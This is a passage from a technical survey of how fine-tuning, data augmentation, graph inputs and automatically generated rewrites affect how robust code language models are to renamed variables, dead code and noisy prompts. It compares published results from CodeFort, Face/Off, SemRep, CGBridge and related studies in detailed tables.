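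- ContraToken compares positions within a program. It applies the same two-way loss to the representations at each aligned pair of unperturbed tokens, Σ_j Σ_k [ g(h_(u_k), h′_(u′_k), H_j) + g(h′_(u′_k), h_(u_k), H_j) ], where H_j holds the representations at all the unperturbed positions in both versions of program j.
- ContraName compares names. It groups the representations of each name's occurrences and computes −log [ Σ_(pairs in the same group) e^(s/τ) / Σ_(all pairs) e^(s/τ) ], once for the original and once for the copy.

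In the example, ContraName puts positions 1 and 7 of the original (both C) in one group and position 8 (I) in another. In the copy, it groups the two Xs at positions 2 and 7 and treats the average of positions 8 and 9 as a single name.

### Models, data and scoring

The team fine-tuned CodeGen-mono models with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters on data from the Stack, a public collection of permissively licensed code that CodeGen had not seen. One copy of each model received ordinary fine-tuning on this data as a control, because new data could improve robustness even without perturbations.

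The 6-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.3 million snippets (5,000 steps of 256), the 2-billion-parameter model on about 2.6 million, and the smallest model on about 136 million (about 266,000 steps of 512). Comparisons between sizes therefore also reflect very different amounts of training.

For models of the same size, the comparison between ordinary fine-tuning and plain augmentation is close to ideal. The full method has a small advantage because it uses more computation per step. Zhang and colleagues report that it needs twice as much memory as plain augmentation for the quarter of examples that have an altered copy.

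The tests used ReCode with sampled output and ten variants, as in the team's tests of the untreated CodeGen models.

### Results by class of change

The table shows robust pass@1 for the 6-billion model, as a percentage.

| Training | Docstring | Function name | Syntax | Format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.83 | 14.36 | 2.20 | 25.47 | 13.71 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.21 | 22.18 | 2.58 | 35.80 | 20.19 |
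| Plain augmentation | 20.51 | 21.88 | 27.66 | 42.18 | 28.06 |
| Full method | 23.13 | 22.53 | 27.70 | 44.87 | 29.56 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average by 6.5 points without any perturbed data. It accounted for nearly all of the improvement on function names and most of it on docstrings. Comparing a robustly trained model only with the original would make these gains look like an effect of robust training. Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect on the syntax score, but augmentation increased it more than tenfold.

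Adding the extra losses to plain augmentation raised the average by only 1.5 points, through gains of about 2.6 points on docstrings and 2.7 on format. The next table gives the averages for all three sizes.

| Training | 350M, ordinary pass@1 | 350M, robust | 2B, ordinary pass@1 | 2B, robust | 6B, ordinary pass@1 | 6B, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.93 | 4.32 | 38.05 | 11.72 | 44.34 | 13.71 |
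| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.67 | 7.52 | 39.61 | 16.66 | 47.27 | 20.19 |
| Plain augmentation | 24.10 | 10.64 | 38.79 | 22.90 | 45.30 | 28.06 |
| Full method | 24.69 | 12.51 | 38.30 | 23.15 | 45.54 | 29.56 |

Plain augmentation achieves 84% of the full method's gain in robust pass@1 over ordinary fine-tuning at 6 billion parameters, 96% at 2 billion and 63% at 350 million. The full method was significantly better than plain augmentation in six of the twelve combinations of model size and rewrite class, and significantly worse in one, syntax at 2 billion. These tests compare pairs of trained models, and the paper does not report repeated training runs, so they do not measure how much the results would vary with retraining.

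Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the full robust training method lowered average pass@1 on clean prompts by 1.7 points at 6 billion parameters and 1.3 points at 2 billion, but raised it by 1.0 point at 350 million. The largest loss was 2.2 points, when the 6-billion model worked from descriptions alone. Every model still scored higher than before any fine-tuning. A developer would give up one or two points on clean prompts to gain six to nine points of average robust pass@1. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often real prompts contain the perturbations on which robustness improved.

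### Dead code accounts for most of the gain

The improvement in robustness is much narrower than the averages suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 kinds of change. For the 6-billion-parameter model, robust training beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than about one point on only four of them, two of which are forms of dead-code insertion.

| Change | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain augmentation | Full method |
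|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 3.32 | 38.86 | 41.16 |
| Dead code, "last" version | 14.39 | 55.13 | 55.15 |
| Blank lines inserted | 39.74 | 46.19 | 48.58 |
| Synonyms in the docstring | 22.11 | 22.78 | 25.06 |
| `for` and `while` exchanged | 50.35 | 50.49 | 50.81 |
| Operands swapped | 51.53 | 51.46 | 51.60 |
| Variable renamed with a name that CodeBERT predicts | 49.12 | 48.17 | 49.35 |
| Variable renamed to a placeholder | 49.28 | 49.05 | 48.14 |
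| Variable renamed to a random string | 37.07 | 37.07 | 36.03 |
| Random typos in the function's name | 29.86 | 28.95 | 28.82 |

For the syntax and format changes, the relevant ordinary scores are 54.46% after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.99% with plain augmentation and 53.16% with the full method. (The paper also prints 54.91% for the first of these, but its reported average fits 54.46%.)

The syntax score was low after ordinary fine-tuning because a model must pass every kind of syntax change, and it failed nearly all the dead-code variants. Once robust training removed that weakness, the syntax score rose to 27.7%, although scores on the other syntax changes stayed the same. Syntax accounts for two thirds of the full method's average gain at this model size.

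Greater consistency between samples is unlikely to explain the improvement. It would also have raised the scores for random renaming and function-name typos, which require ten successes too, but neither rose. The fully trained model passed all ten blank-line variants 48.58% of the time, compared with 53.16% on the unaltered prompt, so sampling noise over ten draws should lower its score by at most about 4.6 points. Random renaming lowered it by 17 points, so most of that drop must be real sensitivity to the names.

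The results also reduce the earlier doubt about whether ReCode's dead-code variants compile, because the robustly trained model passed all ten variants 41% of the time. Broken variants can therefore explain only a small part of why the score was as low as 3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

However, the benchmark's dead code may reveal part of the answer. Under the "last" version, whose name suggests that the block comes at the end of the prompt, the models trained on perturbed code scored higher than they did on unaltered prompts. This happened at all three sizes, with both plain augmentation and the full method. A worst-case score should not exceed the ordinary one unless the altered prompts are easier. One of the paper's own examples shows how they could be. The function has to return `True` if all the items in a list are different, and the altered prompt ends like this:

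```python
    if len(data) == len(set(data)):
        if False:
            return True
    # the completion starts here
```

A correct completion needs `return True` under the first condition and then `return False`. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 6-billion-parameter model wrote only `return False`, as if the first line were already there. The CodeFort model wrote both lines. But the prompt's code contains `return True` only in the dead block. If the tool fills its dead blocks with statements from the whole solution, including the hidden half, a model could learn to copy the dead line instead of ignoring it. It would learn the same habit from the training data, since CodeFort alters complete snippets. Testing with dead code from unrelated programs would show how much of the gain comes from this shortcut.

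Robust training had no clear effect on robustness to renaming, the most obvious case in which a completion has to change with the prompt. Predicted names and placeholders left little room for improvement, because scores after ordinary fine-tuning were already within about five points of the unaltered level. Random strings lowered scores much more, but neither plain augmentation nor the losses aimed at names reduced that drop. The flaw in the pairing loss cannot be the main reason for this failure, because plain augmentation does not use that loss and did no better.

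### Ablations on the smallest model

Zhang and colleagues trained further versions of the 350-million-parameter model to find out what each component adds. The versions in the table below differ in how context-free perturbations were handled during training. All but the two based on ordinary fine-tuning used plain augmentation for context-sensitive perturbations.

| Training | Ordinary pass@1 | Robust pass@1 | Robust drop |
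|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.67 | 7.52 | 68.2% |
| The same, plus ContraSeq | 23.80 | 7.79 | 67.3% |
| Plain augmentation | 24.10 | 10.64 | 55.9% |
| Masked augmentation, 25% altered | 23.77 | 11.10 | 53.3% |
| Masked augmentation, 20% altered | 24.60 | 10.48 | 57.4% |
| Masked batch augmentation | 24.90 | 11.01 | 55.8% |
| The same, plus logit pairing | 24.67 | 11.48 | 53.5% |
| Batch augmentation, pairing and ContraSeq | 24.64 | 11.51 | 53.3% |
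| Batch augmentation, pairing and ContraToken | 23.52 | 11.18 | 52.5% |

Masking raised robust pass@1 by 0.46 points, batch augmentation by 0.53 (compared with the 20% version, which has the same share of altered code), and logit pairing by 0.47. Increasing the share of altered code from 20% to 25% raised it by 0.62 points, more than any of these techniques. A developer might therefore get a similar benefit just by altering more of the data, though the paper does not test shares above 25%.

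ContraSeq added only 0.27 points to ordinary fine-tuning and 0.03 to the strongest combination in the table. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single average for a whole program is too coarse for a model that has to predict each token separately. An encoder model often has to produce one representation for the whole program, so learning to bring two of these representations together is close to its actual task. A generator could give two programs the same average and still choose the wrong variable name at a particular position. ContraSeq also needs large batches to provide enough unrelated programs for comparison, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model.

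The second set of ablations varied the treatment of context-sensitive perturbations. Batch augmentation alone gave a robust pass@1 of 10.75%. Adding name dropout raised this to 10.94%, and adding ContraName instead raised it to 10.87%. Using both gave 10.80%, and adding ContraToken as well lowered it to 10.42%. Hiding arbitrary tokens instead of names gave 10.61% or 10.80%, depending on how many the team hid. These differences are small enough that another training run might change the ranking of the methods.

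The full method reached 12.51% at this size, above every partial version, but its advantage did not consistently carry over to larger models. On syntax, the full method did 2.1 points better than plain augmentation at 350 million parameters, 0.9 points worse at 2 billion, and equally well at 6 billion.

### No search and no unfamiliar changes

CodeFort draws its perturbations at random, so the experiment tests augmentation rather than the min-max procedure that worked for small models. Zhang and colleagues left out adversarial training because it requires too much computation. They considered CodeAttack, which searches for harmful token substitutions. For a snippet of n tokens with l possible substitutions each, it needs on the order of n model runs in the best case and n × l in the worst. At the usual context length of 4,096 tokens, each training example would need at least 4,096 runs.

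That estimate rules out one attack, but not approximations that need less compute, such as the gradient-based search by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which beat augmentation on small models. A similar search might make a generator more robust to renaming, where random draws had no visible effect, or it might only concentrate training on strange names. CodeFort includes no model trained with such a search, so it cannot show which would happen.

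The test also favours CodeFort because the training and test perturbations come from the same collection. The programs differ, so the models cannot succeed by memorising particular solutions. But the training data contained the same styles of dead block, inserted by the same tools, and the models may have learned to recognise those blocks without becoming better at following control flow. To check this, an experimenter could leave dead code out of the training data and see whether the dead-code score still improves. Training on renaming left the renaming scores unchanged, so robustness to kinds of change absent from training seems even less certain.

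Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the CodeGen design and mostly popular benchmarks. They expect the benefits to extend to other real-world code because the training data came from real programs, but they did not test this.

### Later tests on newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated CodeFort on a newer generator. *SemRep* (2026) trains a model on behaviour-preserving transformations and then tests it with ReCode-style changes, but its programming problems consist mainly of calls to the PyTorch library, which leave little code to alter.

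In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested models from the StarCoder, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGen families. They perturbed only natural language, so their results are relevant to CodeFort's docstring class but not to rewrites. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average relative loss from 78.2% to 12.8%, and fine-tuning on perturbed text reduced it to 8.2%. As in CodeFort, training on unaltered data provided most of the robustness to changes in the description.

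Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test of code rewrites in *ObscuraCoder*. They trained pairs of models from scratch, with 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters and the newer Llama design, on about 272 billion tokens per model. For one model in each pair, 88 billion of those tokens were either obfuscated code, in which placeholders such as `VAR_0` replace the original names, or pairs of original and obfuscated programs for the model to translate in both directions. The obfuscation did not add dead code or change loops, so the experiment partly shows whether training on one kind of rewrite helps with others.

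The table gives the 2.8-billion models' pass@1 on altered HumanEval problems, using greedy decoding.

| Change | Ordinary training | With obfuscated code | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 10.22 | 17.03 | 67% |
| `for` and `while` exchanged | 34.13 | 44.88 | 31% |
| Operands swapped | 36.15 | 47.56 | 32% |
| Variable renamed, predicted name | 35.97 | 44.98 | 25% |
| Variable renamed, placeholder | 14.98 | 23.25 | 55% |
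| Variable renamed, random string | 25.76 | 38.13 | 48% |

Every score improved, but so did the model's general ability, with pass@1 on an ordinary Python benchmark rising from 19.16% to 26.34%, a relative gain of 37%. The gains for loops, operands and predicted names are no larger than this, so they do not show that the model became less sensitive to rewrites. The gains for placeholders and random strings are larger, which suggests that training heavily on uninformative names can make a generator more robust to them. CodeFort may have included too few renamings to have this effect, since it altered only a quarter of its snippets and divided those between many kinds of change.

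The score on dead code had the largest relative gain, but only because it started so low. At 17% after training, it was still far below the scores for every other change except placeholder names. By comparison, CodeFort's 2-billion-parameter model went from 3.9% to 32.9% after training directly on dead code. The two studies scored their models differently, so the sizes of these gains are not strictly comparable. Still, training on renamed code appears to have carried over only weakly to dead code.

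## Fine-tuning on renamed code, noisy prompts and equivalent programs

CodeFort mixed a modest number of renamed programs into its training data, but its models stayed just as sensitive to new names. Other researchers have made bigger changes, such as removing the descriptive names from every training program or having a model write equivalent programs itself. Most of their tests involve summarising or classifying code, so the results apply less directly to code generators. Unlike CodeFort's tests, though, several of these use kinds of change that were absent from the training data.

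### Names borrowed from another program

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a test called Face/Off, which presents the same program under different sets of names. It changes only the names that the program itself defines, and it checks that the syntax tree is otherwise identical. There are three ways of renaming:

- Perturbative naming replaces each name with a similar one, chosen with the help of CodeBERT.
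- Anonymous naming uses placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`.
- Confusing naming takes names from an unrelated "donor" program and assigns them by type and order of appearance.

For code completion, the team used HumanEval problems with fairly long solutions and cut each solution at a random point. A model received the function's signature and the first few lines of the body, but not the problem description. The table gives pass@1.

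| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

The donor's names cut pass@1 by 17% to 34%. Placeholders lowered it by 2% to 6% for three of the models, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them. It gained about three percentage points, or at most about five of HumanEval's 164 problems.

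Le and colleagues found the opposite order in output prediction, where the model is given the whole program. In Face/Off's completion test, the model has to infer the function's purpose, and without a description, the function's name is the clearest clue.

This also means that the drop is only partly a failure of robustness. One of the functions computes the mean absolute deviation of a list. Under confusing naming, it becomes `even_odd_count`, and its only visible line assigns the average of the list to `even_count`. A human programmer would notice the conflict but might not guess the intended function. The models' strong results with placeholders are more surprising, because placeholders don't state the purpose either. The models may have recalled HumanEval's published solutions. The printed example also includes a sample call and its result, which would narrow down the task if the real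 prompts contained them too.

### Evidence that outputs follow the false names

A model could score lower because it lacked the helpful names or because the false ones misled it. To distinguish these causes, Shen and colleagues gave models a program with two descriptions, one of the program itself and one of the donor, and asked which one matched the program.

| Names in the program | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4o-mini |
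|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Placeholders | 81.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Donor's | 52.4% | 73.3% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

The three stronger models lost almost no accuracy when the names were uninformative, so the code alone was enough for them to choose correctly. But when the names suggested the donor's description, they picked it in 21% to 27% of cases. This is stronger evidence than the completion scores that the models rely too heavily on names, because a careful reader could have answered correctly.

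Other outputs also became more like the donor's. Summaries of confusingly named programs were closer to the donor's description than to a random one, but were closest to the correct one. In the example above, GPT-3.5-turbo completed `even_odd_count` by counting odd and even numbers and returning the difference. It solved the same problem correctly with placeholders.

In a further test, three models had to identify the type of a single variable in 317 cases where nearby code determines the answer. For example, a variable that starts as an empty list and only has items appended to it must be a list. Renaming the variable changed the models' accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when local code determines the answer. However, this test changed only one name per program and the main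 tests changed all the local names, so the milder edit may explain part of the difference between the results.

### Warning the model, or cleaning the code first

Shen and colleagues tested whether prompting could make models rely less on names when summarising code. They used two kinds of prompt. One included examples of renamed programs with correct summaries. In the other, they warned the model that the names might have been altered and asked it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Some scores on code with misleading names improved, but no prompt raised them to the level reached with the original names.

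The second prompt could not have closed the gap between misleading and original names, because even a perfect replacement produces anonymous code. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.75 in ROUGE-L (a measure of the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference) with the original names, 14.97 with anonymous names and 12.76 with misleading ones. The best prompts for GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did not reach even the score for anonymous code.

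A developer could instead make the replacement with an ordinary renaming tool and have it restore the old names in the output. Going by the completion results, this would raise DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score on misleadingly named code from 57.5% to 89.4%. It would also lower GPT-4o-mini's score on well-named code by about four points, so it is worthwhile only where bad names are common.

Asking a model to restore meaningful code is riskier. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate programs into Python after five kinds of obfuscation, including renaming and dead branches. The models translated either the obfuscated code itself or a version they had first cleaned up. Cleaning lowered pass@1 for six of the seven. GPT-4.1 correctly translated 92.9% of the original programs, 90.0% of the obfuscated ones and 86.8% of the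 cleaned ones. For GPT-4.1, cleaning fixed 69.8% of the translations that obfuscation had broken, but it also broke 8.4% of the much larger number that had survived.

### Training on placeholder names

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models to summarise code, using original programs, anonymised programs or an equal mixture of the two. They never trained on programs with confusing names, so testing on those programs shows whether the training carries over to another kind of renaming. The scores are ROUGE-L.

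| Model | Names in training | Original names | Placeholders | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| CodeBERT | Placeholders | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| CodeBERT | Mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| CodeT5 | Placeholders | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| CodeT5 | Mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
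| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Placeholders | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, training on placeholders alone raised the score on misleading names from 12.31 to 15.95, which closed 37% of the initial gap between the scores on misleading and original names. But the score on ordinary code fell from 22.22 to 20.73.

Training on mixed data kept more of the ordinary score than training only on placeholders and helped just as much with placeholder names, but it added only 0.86 points on misleading names. The other two models show the same pattern. This is likely because a model trained on both kinds of program learns to use descriptive names when it sees them and to read the code more closely when it sees placeholders. It would then use misleading names too, because they look descriptive. Training only on placeholders gives the model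 no practice in relying on names.

If this explanation is right, adding some anonymised programs to a training set will mostly make a model more robust to anonymised programs. For the same reason, a mixture like CodeFort's might do little for robustness to renaming in general, although CodeFort used other kinds of names and a different task.

However, ROUGE-L is a weak measure of understanding. When the team shuffled all the tokens in each program, GPT-3.5-turbo still scored 15.04, higher than its score on intact programs with misleading names. A summary can evidently get much of its score by mentioning the right topic.

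### Fine-tuning on noisy instructions

In the largest set of training experiments, Liu and colleagues perturbed the instructions but not the code. They made 32 perturbed versions of a dataset of 30,087 programming exercises with answers, then fine-tuned six models on each version and on the original, which gave 198 fine-tuned models. The starting models have 1 to 7 billion parameters, and two of them are the same CodeLlama model at different numerical precision.

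The noise included character-level changes such as typos and altered capitals, word-level changes such as synonyms and different inflections, and sentence-level changes such as a shift of tense or translation into another language and back. The next table gives HumanEval pass@1 for models trained on the original exercises and for models trained on a mixture of all the perturbations.

| Model | Clean prompts, ordinary training | Clean prompts, noisy training | Noisy prompts, ordinary training | Noisy prompts, noisy training |
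|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 21.3 | 20.2 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 25.3 | 24.3 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| CodeGen-2B | 13.8 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.4 | 33.0 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B, half precision | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 51.5 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 42.4 |

Liu and colleagues measure robustness by relative degradation, the percentage by which pass@1 falls on noisy prompts. It was 8.2% after noisy training and 12.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a model can reduce this percentage just by doing worse on clean prompts, and that accounts for much of the improvement. Noisy training lowered average pass@1 by 1.0 point on clean prompts and raised it by only 0.5 points on noisy ones. All of that gain came from the two copies of CodeLlama. The other four models did slightly worse on noisy prompts on average, and DeepSeek-Coder lost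 2.8 points.

The untreated models' average degradation of 78.2% is also suspiciously large. StarCoderBase-1B fell from 15.3% to 3.4% under sentence-level changes alone. In the original ReCode tests, the average drop from docstring changes was only 60.7%, even under the stricter worst-case rule. This suggests that something besides the wording may have changed, such as the prompt's layout. If so, ordinary fine-tuning may have helped mainly by teaching the models to handle the format.

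#### Type, proportion and amount of noise

Training on character-level noise or on the full mixture worked best across the six models when measured by relative degradation. Sentence-level training had no significant effect. The Pass@1 results differ from this pattern for StarCoderBase-1B, the model with the most detailed results.

| Test prompts | Ordinary training | Character noise | Word noise | Sentence noise | All three |
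|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character noise | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word noise | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentence noise | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

Word-level training more than halved this model's relative degradation on character noise, from 33% to 15%, but the model solved only 0.2 points more of the noisy problems. On word noise, word-level training did worse than ordinary training. Sentence-level training, supposedly the least useful, gave better results than word-level training in every row. Training on one kind of noise raised absolute scores on the others only slightly, if at all, and training on character noise lowered the scores for both word and sentence noise. Only training on the full mixture matched or beat ordinary training on all three kinds of noise, but it lowered the score on clean prompts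 by 1.1 points.

The team varied the share of perturbed exercises in the training data from 0% to 100%, with three random draws for each intermediate ratio. They recommend perturbing 50% to 70% of the data. At 70%, CodeLlama-7B's relative degradation was about 20 points lower than after ordinary training, and it performed slightly worse on clean prompts. Perturbing less than 30% improved robustness less, while perturbing 90% or more improved it further but reduced accuracy. The trend was uneven, and the best ratio differed between models.

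With 60% of the exercises perturbed, doubling the dataset to about 60,000 examples cut relative degradation by 25% to 35% for four of the six models. Tripling it brought no further benefit for most of them. The number of passes through the data seems to have stayed the same, so a bigger dataset also meant more training steps, and the comparison does not separate the effects of more data and more training.

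These results apply only indirectly to code rewrites. Liu and colleagues did not test changes to function or variable names, and a typo in an instruction, unlike a renamed variable, does not change the correct completion. The finding about proportions also may not transfer, since mixed data in Face/Off preserved ordinary performance but did little to protect against misleading names.

### Rewarding a model for writing equivalent programs

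In all these experiments, the model passively receives altered inputs. *SemRep* makes the rewriting part of the model's task. In the first stage of training, the model reads a program and writes another that should behave the same. Training then favours attempts that earn a higher reward than the model's other attempts at the same program. The reward is

R = 1.3 × [the new program compiles] + 0.5 × [its outputs match the original's on the tests]

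where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Exact copies earn nothing, but small changes such as renaming a variable count. A program that compiles and behaves wrongly still gets 1.3 of the possible 1.8. The smaller term nevertheless matters, because it decides between attempts that all compile.

In the second stage, the model learns to edit programs according to instructions, with rewards for edits that compile, preserve the tested behaviour and make the requested change. At test time it first writes an equivalent version of the program and then edits that version. In one example, the instruction was to run a series of calls in parallel. The model first moved the code for a single call into a helper function, which made the parallel version easy to write. A model that tried to make the whole change in one step wrote code that returned the results in the wrong order.

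The comparison model is the same 32-billion-parameter QwQ model, fine-tuned only on editing for the same total number of steps. The robustness test used EditBench, a set of real editing tasks, rather than the team's PyTorch benchmark, and perturbed docstrings, syntax and format as ReCode does.

| Model | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, perturbed | Share of tasks with unchanged results |
|---|---|---|---|
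| QwQ-32B | 50.93% | 47.22% | 76.85% |
| QwQ-32B, fine-tuned on editing | 53.70% | 50.93% | 75.00% |
| o4-mini | 57.41% | 53.70% | 83.33% |
| QwQ-32B, trained with *SemRep* | 57.41% | 53.70% | 88.89% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 108 tasks, in which perturbation changed the test results on 12 tasks for the model trained to write equivalent programs and on 27 for the model fine-tuned only on editing. The paper's headline claim of a 6.7% gain in robustness matches the comparison with o4-mini. The lead over the model fine-tuned only on editing is larger, at 13.9 points.

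The new model had no such advantage in pass@1, which fell by 3.7 points for both it and the untreated model, and by 2.8 points for the baseline. The training therefore seems to have made outcomes more stable without reducing the average drop in pass@1. Some of that stability may be unrelated to the rewrites, because the model sampled its output at a temperature of 0.7. The scores also combine changes to docstrings with changes to code, so they do not isolate robustness to code rewrites.

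*SemRep* acknowledges that the reward depends on tests. A model that changes behaviour the tests don't cover can therefore still earn the full reward, and training would then reinforce the mistake.

### Giving a model the program's graph

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and gives it a graph of the program as extra input. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, CGBridge. Its graph combines the program's syntax tree with links for execution order and data flow. A small neural network processes the graph, and a second component turns the result into 32 lists of numbers. CGBridge puts these before the ordinary prompt as a "soft prompt", which takes up token positions but doesn't correspond to any words.

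The team trained the added parts on about 270,000 program graphs and then on each task. For the renaming test, they replaced function names and internal variables with random identifiers and asked for summaries, which another language model rated from 0 to 4.

| Method | 1.5B, original | 1.5B, renamed | 7B, original | 7B, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.70 | 2.59 | 2.78 | 2.71 |
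| Ordinary fine-tuning (LoRA) | 2.85 | 2.36 | 2.83 | 2.40 |
| Graph written out as text | 2.66 | 1.90 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| CGBridge | 3.18 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.22 |

CGBridge lost 1.6% and 0.3% of its score at the two sizes. The models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lost 17.2% and 15.2% and scored below the original models on renamed code. Fine-tuning improved their summaries of well-named programs but apparently made them rely more on the names. In CodeFort, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning improved robustness to several changes. Fine-tuning on a narrow task with informative names may encourage models to rely on those names in a way that training on varied code does not.

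CGBridge keeps the text of each identifier in the graph, and the language model still reads the renamed program, so CGBridge's stability must come from how the added parts use the structure. Including structure does not guarantee robustness, since writing the same kind of graph out in words made the models much more fragile. Face/Off also found that GraphCodeBERT, which trains on data flow, was only partly protected. Confusing names cut its code-search score by 51%, compared with 60% for CodeBERT.

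The judge's ratings combine relevance, consistency, coherence and fluency, so a fluent but mistaken summary can still score fairly well. Chen and colleagues also used CGBridge to translate Python into Java, and 98.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs ran correctly, but they tested renaming only on summaries. Code completion would raise another difficulty because a half-written program has only a partial graph.

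### Generating new rewrites automatically

A defence can train only on the rewrites that somebody has implemented. Auto-SPT, the system by Hooda and colleagues that invents rewrites, widens the supply in three steps. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads five programs and proposes a rewrite that would apply to all of them and differs from those already on the list. Next, the model writes 20 candidate programs that carry out the rewrite. The system tries them on 1,000 sample programs and keeps the one with the highest value of

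average over programs of (1 if the tests still pass, otherwise 0) × (distance from the original)

where the distance comes from a clone detector. The last step searches for combinations. It applies every rewrite to the current program, discards any result that fails the tests, keeps the five versions furthest from the original and repeats.

This produced 20 new rewrites. Each applies to between 11 and 840 of the 1,000 sample programs, and every program had at least nine that applied. Using different kinds of rewrite moved programs further from their originals than adding implementations of the same kinds. With one implementation each of four common rewrites, the search moved programs an average distance of 0.514, as measured by CodeBERT. The distance was 0.533 with 20 implementations of the same four, and 0.947 with the 20 new rewrites.

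Hooda and colleagues then fine-tuned CodeBERT to detect clones, rewriting each training program with a probability of one half. They used only the four common rewrites, which included renaming identifiers and exchanging `for` and `while` loops. They made two versions of the training data, one with ReCode's implementations of these rewrites and one with Auto-SPT's.

Training on ReCode's implementations of the four rewrites helped mainly against those implementations, and brought only minor improvements against Auto-SPT's versions of the same rewrites. Training on Auto-SPT's implementations helped against both sets, but only slightly against the 20 new rewrites. A model can therefore learn to handle one tool's loop conversions without becoming much more robust to loop conversions in general. CodeFort's gains may be similarly specific to ReCode's tools.

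The experiment did not include training on the 20 new rewrites, so it leaves open whether training on more varied rewrites would produce broader robustness. It also did not include a code generator, which might have learned to write such convoluted code itself.

### Results on changes absent from training

These studies differ in how far their tests depart from the training data, and in what the training costs on ordinary inputs.

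| Study | Altered inputs in training | Unfamiliar changes in the test | Effect on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Placeholder names only | Names from other programs | Loss of 1.0 to 1.8 ROUGE-L points |
| Liu and colleagues | One level of noise in the instructions | The other two levels | Loss of 0.6 to 4.2 points of pass@1 for StarCoderBase-1B |
| *SemRep* | Equivalent programs written by the model | ReCode-style changes, though the kinds may overlap | Gain of 3.7 points over fine-tuning on editing |
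| Chen and colleagues | None | Random names | Gain of 0.3 to 0.4 over LoRA, on a scale of 0 to 4 |
| Hooda and colleagues | Four common rewrites | Other implementations, and 20 new rewrites | Not reported |

Training on altered examples alone usually lowers ordinary performance somewhat, and the gains transfer poorly to other kinds of alteration. Training on placeholder names transferred best, closing 30% to 41% of the gap on misleading names, but both conditions involve renaming. The two methods that improved ordinary scores changed more than the training examples. CGBridge adds 181 million parameters and increases the 7-billion-parameter model's response time from about 299 to 371 milliseconds. The model trained to write equivalent programs has to generate an extra program before each edit.

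*ConceptCoder* (2026) used a harsher test of unfamiliar changes, in vulnerability detection. It renamed variables and inserted dead calls using names that had appeared in training only with the opposite label, so a model that relied on those names would tend to give the wrong answer. As in most of the other studies, the changes did not alter the correct answer. Adding training on programming concepts improved robustness over ordinary fine-tuning for every model tested, with larger gains for the smaller ones, but the StarCoder models still performed poorly.

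No experiment covered here trains a generator on renamed code and then tests it on completing programs with misleading names. The models that Paul and colleagues trained on obfuscated code would be natural candidates for this test, since the team replaced up to 90% of the names in a training program. However, *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) reports that its team could not obtain public copies of those models, so an outside group would probably have to retrain them.

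## Certificates for classifiers and for generated code

Adversarial training can make attacks on a model fail more often, but it cannot rule out a stronger attack that nobody has tried. A certificate is a proved bound, so it can rule out such attacks for a stated set of changes. The best-developed certificate for code models covers variable renaming in classifiers, and its published proof has two gaps. For code generators, there is a theory of what a certificate would contain, but no one seems to have produced one for a real model.

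### A vote over altered copies

Randomized smoothing is a common way to certify large models because it needs only their outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input barely changes the collection of copies, so it can only slightly change how often each label appears.

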